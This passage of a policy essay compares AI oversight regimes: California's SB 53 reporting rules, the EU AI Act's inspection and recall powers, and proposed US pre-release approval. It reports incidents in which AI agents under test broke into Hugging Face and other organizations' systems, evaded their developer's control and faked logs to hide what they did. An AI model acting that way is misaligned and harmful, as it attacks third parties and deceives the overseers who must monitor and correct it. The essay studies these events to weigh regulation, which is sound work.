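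Yet a state official told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident, and Arnold and Llerena had already compared the breach with each. They say that New York and Illinois use the same definition.

One category of reportable incident is unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was injured at Hugging Face, so this category can't apply. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, which means a risk involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The financial harm was too limited to qualify. The law also covers loss of control over a model, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had arguably lost control of its agents,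 and it would have had to report the incident if one person had been hurt as a result.

A company must also report a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This applies only if the deception both occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody outside the company knew if the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Deception is much easier to argue now that METR and Redwood Research have described the faked logs in a report from later in August. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI either, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

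The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena thought this breach fell far short of an event that kills dozens of people. But the agents had carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Those are two of the three kinds of behavior in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and the breach failed to meet that definition only because of its scale. The state's reading is reasonable, but the official gave it before METR's report came out, and a court could plausibly have reached the opposite conclusion.

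A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the result, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That limit is sensible, because AI companies face phishing emails and stolen passwords like everyone else, and an agency that received a report of each one could miss the few that mattered. But here the company's own product carried out the attack, and the agency could tell that apart from an ordinary breach without waiting for somebody to get hurt. Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that a company may not be able to tell whether an incident involved deception or raised catastrophic risk until somebody has investigated it, and the report is supposed to prompt the investigation. They also argue that such a brief report takes a company very little effort, so the state can ask for more of them.

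Even a clear duty to report might have changed less than its supporters hoped. OpenAI could have met it with a short confidential statement to the state, and the public would still have depended on Hugging Face and on what OpenAI chose to reveal. A duty to report the irregular activity in May might have mattered more, because it would have given the state some warning before the attack on Hugging Face, though SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a test.

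Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either, according to Mission Local. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law had so far done poorly by its supporters' own standard, since the most important evidence of the year reached lawmakers through companies' voluntary disclosures.

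### Attempts to widen the law

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until after Newsom signed it. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face breach, but apparently not a model that faked its logs without leaving the company's network, even though the developer might have come just as close to losing control. Calvin, who had criticized OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many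 policymakers.

The legislature had not changed the definition by November, when Newsom's administration recommended broader incident reporting as part of a much larger package. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the package, which would also take California beyond disclosure by having the state set baseline safety standards for every AI company. A minimum standard would address the problem of vague promises, because a company could no longer lower its obligations by rewriting its framework.

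Bauer-Kahan introduced a similar bill, AB 1, on December 7. It would extend reporting requirements to loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Companies would have 24 hours to report them, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would also lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, as Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reported. The legislature can take it up in January 2027.

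The lower threshold might also expand what companies' frameworks must cover, because SB 53 uses catastrophic risk to determine both which accidents companies must report and which dangers their frameworks must address. If AB 1 kept that link, companies might have to write assessments and safeguards for any foreseeable accident of the listed kinds that could seriously injure one person. That is a much bigger demand than a short incident report, though some people will welcome it. To avoid this, Arnold and Llerena suggest using broad categories where a report takes little work and keeping narrow ones for more burdensome disclosures.

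### Can a state force a company to speak?

A broader disclosure law could also violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects the right of people and companies not to speak. Courts usually let governments require companies to disclose plain facts about a product, such as its ingredients, but they are more skeptical of laws that make a company give an opinion on a disputed subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

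xAI, which like X belonged to Elon Musk, brought a similar case in December 2025. It challenged AB 2013, a separate California law that makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of the data they used for training. xAI argued that the law compelled it to speak, took its trade secrets without compensation, and was too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. That was a preliminary ruling, and it did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

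SB 53 is less vulnerable to the trade-secret argument because it lets companies redact their secrets. It may be more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, because a framework sets out a company's judgment about when a model becomes dangerous, which people strongly dispute, while a list of datasets is factual. If a state made companies explain those judgments in more detail, it would learn more but also give them a stronger argument in court.

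### What restaurant grades did

No study has yet measured whether SB 53 prevented any accidents, and nobody knows how companies would have behaved without it. Restaurant hygiene grades allow a cleaner comparison. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. For years this was a popular example of disclosure that worked.

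In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) reanalyzed the illness figures with more data, and the effect did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades were introduced, so admissions in Los Angeles would have dropped anyway as it faded. When the researchers applied the original method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit. The higher inspection scores do not prove that hygiene improved, since inspectors may have become more generous once a bad grade could drive away a restaurant's customers.

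The grades may still have done some good that the data are too noisy to show. But they had advantages that AI disclosure lacks. Government inspectors graded restaurants on a common scale, anyone could read the grades from the sidewalk, and diners who saw a C could eat elsewhere. AI companies write their own frameworks in their own terms, and much of the danger falls on people who never chose the product. Hugging Face, for example, could still have been hacked even if it had read everything OpenAI published.

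The American paper mills are a more encouraging precedent. They also reported on themselves, but they had numerical limits to meet. If a mill reported 12 tons of pollution against a limit of 10, the report alone proved a violation. A summary of an AI company's risk assessment can do that only if the company has made a commitment specific enough to break.

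## What can a regulator with powers of inspection and recall achieve?

A regulator that can inspect AI models doesn't have to rely on a developer's own summary of their risks. It can demand the test results behind the summary, run its own tests, and order the developer to change or withdraw a model if it finds a danger. The European Union's AI Act gives these powers to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which exercises them through its AI Office. Christoph ranks them among the most far-reaching powers that any government has claimed over frontier AI. They took effect on August 2, 2026, and the AI Office immediately faced a difficult case, because OpenAI had said twelve days earlier that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

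### Which models the rules cover

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Every company that provides one must document it for the authorities and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

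Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because these models may pose "systemic risk". Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the Act's definition, which covers risks that are specific to such models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on them. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

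A regulator can't easily measure any of that, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold. It may do so after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel needs only a simple majority to issue an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The EU can therefore regulate a company that builds a dangerous model with unusually little computation, while California would have to change its law to do the same.

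A developer must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of these models. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The Commission's list of risks includes cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control and help with weapons. Unlike California's law, the Act requires a developer to reduce the risks regardless of what its own policy promises, but it sets no numerical target for the reduction.

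### The Code of Practice

The voluntary Code of Practice fills in some of the Act's detail, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company outside the Code must still obey the Act, but has to work out for itself how to prove that it does.

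A company that signs the Code mostly gains an easier relationship with the regulator. Christoph explains that the Commission's guidelines offer signatories more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and must answer in more detail. The Act also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. These benefits are modest, and a company might reasonably give them up to avoid making written promises that a regulator could later cite against it. Outsiders can't check whether Meta has faced more questions, because the Commission hasn't published the names of the companies it has written to.

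In an open letter to EU leaders (summarized in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell raised the concern that the Code relies too heavily on what companies say about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, such as those about how much computing they use and how their models score in tests.

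### From a question to a recall

The Commission's mildest power is to request information, under Article 91 of the Act. In each request, the Commission must state what it wants to know and why, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or misleading answer. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send another request and then fine the company. Even this is more than California can do under SB 53. A company that chooses what to disclose can leave out an awkward test result, but it can't lawfully withhold that result when the Commission requires it to answer a specific question about the test.

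Article 92 allows the AI Office to examine a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the developer is complying if the documents leave that unclear. Until August 2026, the Office relied on companies to volunteer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that regulators otherwise had no hands-on access to frontier models, and that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber.

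Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can now demand, among other things, a model's source code and weights, the computers that run it, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the inspectors do. Otherwise, the company could read the inspectors' test questions and train its next model to pass them.

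The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, and it must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. Many people who know how to test frontier models work with the companies that build them, so applying this rule strictly would leave few candidates. Developers also reasonably object to handing over weights, since each additional person with access gives thieves another way to steal them. To reduce that risk, the regulation requires experts to maintain security protocols throughout their appointment.

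The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to order a developer to comply with the basic duties, such as documentation and copyright, without examining the model first. The Commission can order measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. The article sets no similar condition for these harsher orders, though a court would presumably want strong evidence before upholding one.

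An evaluation could take months, and a developer that released a model too early would keep its lead in the meantime. The July regulation lets the Commission act faster. If it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and has initial evidence of a violation, it can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can therefore skip the lower steps of the enforcement pyramid. In the earlier example, a company gained $200 million by releasing a model two weeks early, and a month's suspension across a large market could cancel much of that gain. But the Commission would have to learn of the violation quickly and accept the anger of everyone who relied on the model.

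A recall also cannot reach every copy or use of a model. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off for European customers within hours. But if the developer has published the weights, thousands of people may have copies that a regulator cannot retrieve. A ban on sales in the EU also does not stop a company from using the model internally at its laboratory in San Francisco. The attack on Hugging Face came from that kind of internal use.

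The Commission and a developer can also settle. Before ordering any measures, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make these commitments legally binding and close the case, then reopen it if the developer breaks them. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often change their behavior to end an investigation without any finding that they broke the rules. Settling can save both sides years in court. But the FTC's 2012 order against Facebook was also a settlement, and the agency took until 2019 to penalize the company for allegedly violating it.

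The regulator can back all of these powers with fines, though even the 3% maximum may be too little to outweigh a large gain, as the earlier arithmetic showed. The same maximum applies to a company that ignores a request, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to its model. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for obstruction, but ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists only one maximum. If the maximum for obstruction were 1%, a company with revenue of $50 billion could save up to $1 billion by withholding a document that proved a serious violation.

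Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can also see the evidence against it. The Commission normally has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Each formal step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time in court. A slow regulator needs that much time, but a company racing to release its next model may not worry much about a fine that could be ten years away.

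### The first four months

OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, even though a California official concluded that the breach fell below that state's reporting threshold. The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of July, and it began using its formal powers three weeks after they took effect.

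On August 24 the AI Office sent its first requests, headed "Simple request for information" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety.

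Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission's safety questions covered how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. In October she added that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

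Much of this exchange is hidden from the public. Virkkunen did not name the companies, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately say whether they had heard from the Commission. She said some developers received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. So outsiders can't tell from a missing request whether the AI Office trusts a company or hasn't got around to it. The answers are also confidential. That may encourage companies to be frank, but it prevents journalists and watchdog groups from comparing the answers with what the companies do. The Midas Project could make that comparison with OpenAI's framework because OpenAI had published it.

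In September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

In October the Commission sought information from OpenAI, whose models had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic, whose models had attacked three other organizations. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin wrote, citing Euronews. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices afterward.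 It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on October 9 to discuss loss of control and the monitoring problem.

By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. After four months, requesting information, its mildest power, was the only one it had publicly used against the two companies.

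Even so, the requests may have produced a more reliable count of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic than California's law did, because a developer that gives the Commission a false count now risks a fine. If the Commission asks every frontier developer the same question, it can find out whether the companies that disclosed incidents were more careless than the others or just more honest about them.

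### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic have a serious possible defense, because the Act exempts "research, testing and development" on models that are not yet on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Lawmakers and lawyers told MLex (2026) that the law might need an update to cover models at this stage. The exemption makes more sense for a university that trains a model and never releases it than for a company whose experiment breaks into somebody else's computers.

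The Commission can argue that it is not trying to regulate the experiment itself. Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act also requires a developer to notify the Commission while it is still developing one of the most advanced models, which suggests that some duties begin before release. But a duty to notify is much narrower than a duty to run tests safely, and a court could accept the first without the second.

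The exemption protects OpenAI less well if GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, was already on sale in the EU, because a developer must keep reducing the risks of a model it sells. But the version in the test had its safety filters switched off, and OpenAI could say that customers never had access to that version. According to Cornelißen, the Commission has declined to say which versions of the models are available in the EU.

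If the companies won this argument, the EU's strongest powers would apply only after a model reached the market. The Commission could still recall a model that attacked a customer, but it would have little control over the most powerful models during the months when only their developers use them.

### Should the regulator talk first?

In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office called technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and said this would not change in August. It said it would use its formal powers where the dialogues were not enough.

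There are good reasons for this approach. The regulator is still working out exactly what the Act's duty to reduce systemic risk requires, so it would be unfair to fine a company for misreading it. Early fines could also make engineers less candid. A company that agrees to seal its test environment can start the same week, while one that expects a fine may wait for legal advice. The AI Office has few enforcement staff, and a contested case could occupy many of them.

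The argument against it is that companies will learn what they can get away with. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigned for early use of the powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models rather than wait for a disaster. The open letter to EU leaders asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

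The training-data summaries are a useful test of whether dialogue works, because anyone can see whether a company has published one. The duty to publish them began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could punish companies for ignoring it. Euractiv found that many developers had published only a sketchy summary or none. Virkkunen said the August copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required form or had not answered informal questions. Some of the gaps may concern older models, which have until August 2027 to comply, but that deadline does not excuse a failure to answer the questions.

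That year shows how companies behaved when the regulator could only ask. It doesn't show how they will respond to a friendly request backed by the threat of a fine, which is how the enforcement pyramid should work. One hint comes from the American paper mills, which responded to fines but not detectably to formal notices. The AI Office needs to set deadlines for its dialogues and use a stronger power when a company misses them, though it doesn't need to fine every company that makes a mistake. Its quick move to formal requests in August was a reasonable start.

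### How long the case against X took

The Commission's record under another law, the Digital Services Act, gives some idea of what a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic would involve. The Act requires large online platforms to reduce the risks they create. Its rules for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and that December the Commission opened proceedings against X, Elon Musk's social network. Christoph notes that none of the Commission's early cases led to a fine within the first year.

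In December 2025, almost two years after opening its case against X, the Commission fined the company €120 million for a misleading "verified" checkmark, an inadequate public database of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers who wanted its data. That fine would be about one day's sales for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, though X is much smaller. Anyone could check these charges by looking at the website. The Commission had still not decided the harder question of whether X was doing enough to manage the risks from illegal content. A case about how an AI company assesses the risks of its tests would be much more like that undecided question.

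Christoph argues that the early investigations mattered even without fines, because platforms began to take the rules seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions. He offers no measurements, and X's later conduct gives some reason to doubt him. In January 2026, less than two months after the fine, the Commission opened another investigation into X after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared on the platform. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that the investigation concerned Grok, the AI tool built into X. The fine had punished different failings, so it may have had no bearing on Grok, but two years of official attention had not made the company cautious about a risky new feature.

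If the Grok case takes as long as the first X case, a decision would come in early 2028. Lawmakers moved faster, amending the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. At the same pace, a case against OpenAI that opened that month would end in late 2028, by which time the company will probably have replaced the models involved several times.

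The Commission can act much more quickly when a company gives in. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards program. TikTok suspended it within days, and by August the Commission had made the program's permanent withdrawal from the EU legally binding. OpenAI and Anthropic could offer similar commitments about how they contain their models during tests. Those commitments would be harder to check, because the Commission would have to send somebody inside a sealed test environment, whereas anyone with a phone could see whether TikTok's rewards were gone.

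## Should powerful models need government approval before release?

The European Commission investigates models after people have started using them. The company keeps earning money during the investigation, and the Commission has to show that something is wrong. Pre-release approval shifts the burden of proof to the company, which can't sell the model until it shows that the model is safe enough.

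When a company needs approval before release, delay penalizes it much as a fine would. If a new model would bring in a tenth of the imaginary company's $50 billion annual revenue, each week without permission costs it about $100 million in sales. California would have to prove 100 violations of SB 53 to fine it that much. The regulator doesn't have to win a case first, and a company that launched without permission would almost certainly be caught, because nobody can launch a major product in secret. The company therefore has a strong reason to finish its tests early and answer questions quickly. But it mainly wants to pass, which isn't quite the same as wanting a safe model, and it will complain to politicians if the regulator is slow.

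### What drug approval shows

Medicines are the best-known example of products that need government approval before sale. Under a 1938 law, an American company with a new drug had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that it was safe, but the application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She kept asking for better evidence, which restarted the 60 days each time. Thalidomide was still off the American market in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, so companies now have to wait for the FDA to approve a drug. Congress also required them to prove that the drug is effective as well as safe.

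Kelsey avoided the error of approving a harmful product, but the FDA did approve the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it five years later because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Regulators can also err by holding back a useful product. They usually take less blame for this, but AIDS activists in the late 1980s protested against slow decisions and helped push the FDA to create faster routes to approval.

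A better test can reduce both errors, but with the same test, a stricter regulator can stop more dangerous models only by holding back more harmless ones. Suppose companies submit 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. (These numbers are also invented.) The test catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags a tenth of the 190 harmless models, which is 19. The regulator holds back 27 models, most of them harmless, and lets 2 dangerous ones through. Ignoring the harm from making everyone wait for the test, holding back those 27 is worthwhile if the public gains more than about 2.4 times as much from stopping a dangerous model as it loses from holding back a harmless one (19 divided by 8). Almost anyone would accept that trade to prevent a thousand deaths, but hardly anyone would to prevent rude chatbot answers. If the test flagged a tenth of models at random, it would catch only 1 of the 10 dangerous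 ones, and the ratio would rise to 19.

### From a request to a license

Governments can demand much less of AI companies than the FDA demands of drug companies. With voluntary testing, a company lets government experts try a model and can ignore what they find. With mandatory testing but no veto, the company must undergo the test or a third-party audit, but it still decides whether to release the model. With a power to block, an authority can stop a release. Under a full license, the company can't release the model until the authority approves it.

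| Design | If the authority does nothing | Who must prove what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Release | Nobody has to prove anything | US frontier models in 2026 |
| Mandatory testing, no veto | Release | The company, that it did the test | Illinois's safety audits |
| Power to block | Release | The authority, that there is a danger | US drugs, 1938–1962 (in part) |
| Full license | No release | The company, that the product is safe | US drugs since 1962 |

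The last two designs differ most when the evidence is poor. If tests can't settle whether a model is dangerous, an authority with the power to block its release will struggle to justify doing so, and the model goes on sale. If the developer needs a license first, the same uncertainty keeps the model off the market.

### How voluntary testing works now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first such agreements in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, giving it access to their major new models before and after release.

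Such agreements can work well when the company wants to know about the problems testers find. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together they could have let an attacker take control of a session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. OpenAI had no reason to keep those flaws. The agreement would face a much harder test if CAISI found that OpenAI shouldn't release a profitable model at all.

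In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that added a second kind of voluntary review, a 30-day window in which companies can give national security agencies early access to the models that are best at hacking. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the order also creates a voluntary clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate on cybersecurity.

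The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework for testing models' hacking capabilities in these reviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But it did not publish the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also wouldn't say who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The document was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

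Like the European Commission's inspectors, US officials have good reason to hide their test questions from developers, but that doesn't explain why they hide the start date. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith". When a test is secret, the public has little else to rely on.

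In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting Trump. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it has four points and focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Public evidence suggests that the companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments kept about half of them, so companies may not fully keep this "morally binding" commitment either.

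### The NSA's reported request

The government may already do more than its published rules allow. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, occasionally slows unreleased models. He wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models or his sources, so outsiders can't check how firm those decisions were.

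One such case became partly public in December 2026. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics that could help break encryption. On December 3 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (summarized in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei wrote that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work.

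The companies answered with a joint statement on December 5, published by Anthropic (2026). They confirmed that while testing unreleased models they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods. They did not announce a pause, and they defended the research on the grounds that early discovery gives defenders time and that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from finding the same flaws.

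Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

If the New York Times is right, the government got an early warning, a say in what the companies disclosed, and secrecy about the methods. It is much less clear whether the government got a pause, and VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had stopped. The companies gave up little by agreeing to secrecy, since no company wants to hand its methods to a rival. Their argument for continuing is good, and many cryptographers would make it too, but the companies had a stake in the decision they were making. An informal request also leaves no written order for a court to review.

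### The House bills

Several proposals in Congress would give federal oversight a legal basis. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. It would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks much like California's, with penalties of up to $1 million per day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also write CAISI into law, but CAISI's standards would be voluntary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*.

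Under this draft, each company would still decide when to release a model, so it would have no government refusal to appeal. The penalty wouldn't change that decision much. The imaginary company's new model earns about $14 million a day, so the company would make more by releasing it and paying the maximum daily penalty than by waiting.

Parts of the draft then advanced separately. The House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill on CAISI in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for these companies' frameworks, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section*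 (2026). Those requirements would close the biggest gap in SB 53, which lets companies decide how much to commit to in their frameworks.

Large developers would undergo annual independent audits and publish a transparency report before deploying a new model. The largest would also need continuing assessments by licensed "independent verification organizations", which would judge whether their frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50's summary of the bill. However, only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or limit a model, and only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that defied the order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million and possible criminal charges, according to PolicyRisk. The imaginary company earns $10 million in less than two hours, so the threat of prosecution would matter more than the fine. The company could ordinarily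 challenge such an order in federal court, as companies can with most final federal agency decisions.

The FRONTIER Act combines mandatory checks with an emergency power to block models that pose imminent risks. That power is easier to use against a model that is already attacking hospitals than against one that might help somebody build a weapon next year.

Critics have also found weaknesses in how the bill would work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions establishes the Under Secretary's office, which would have to produce its main regulations within 180 days. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the bill dropped the earlier draft's whistleblower protections. Employees could still report dangers through the confidential incident-reporting system, but they might lose their jobs for it. That would also make auditors'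 work harder, because they learn a lot from employees who are willing to talk.

A separate House bill from July would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted a committee to debate and amend the FRONTIER Act in September and hoped to add rules on containing models during tests, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to two committees on July 23.

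### The Senate draft

Senate negotiators discussed a broader power that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report. The company could challenge the decision in federal court. The article says the draft would also give developers a "duty of care", an obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary might also be able to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

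Requiring that proof would shift part of the burden to the company, but only when the Secretary asked for it. The effect of an appeal would depend on whether the block stayed in force during the case. If it did, the company would be in nearly the same position as a drug maker without a license. If the judge suspended the block, people could be using the model for months before anyone decided whether it was safe.

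The senators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, Stan reported. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The talks had stalled by the end of September. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said the committee could not take up the bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). That left the short session between the election and the end of the current Congress on January 3, 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

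### What would a company have to prove?

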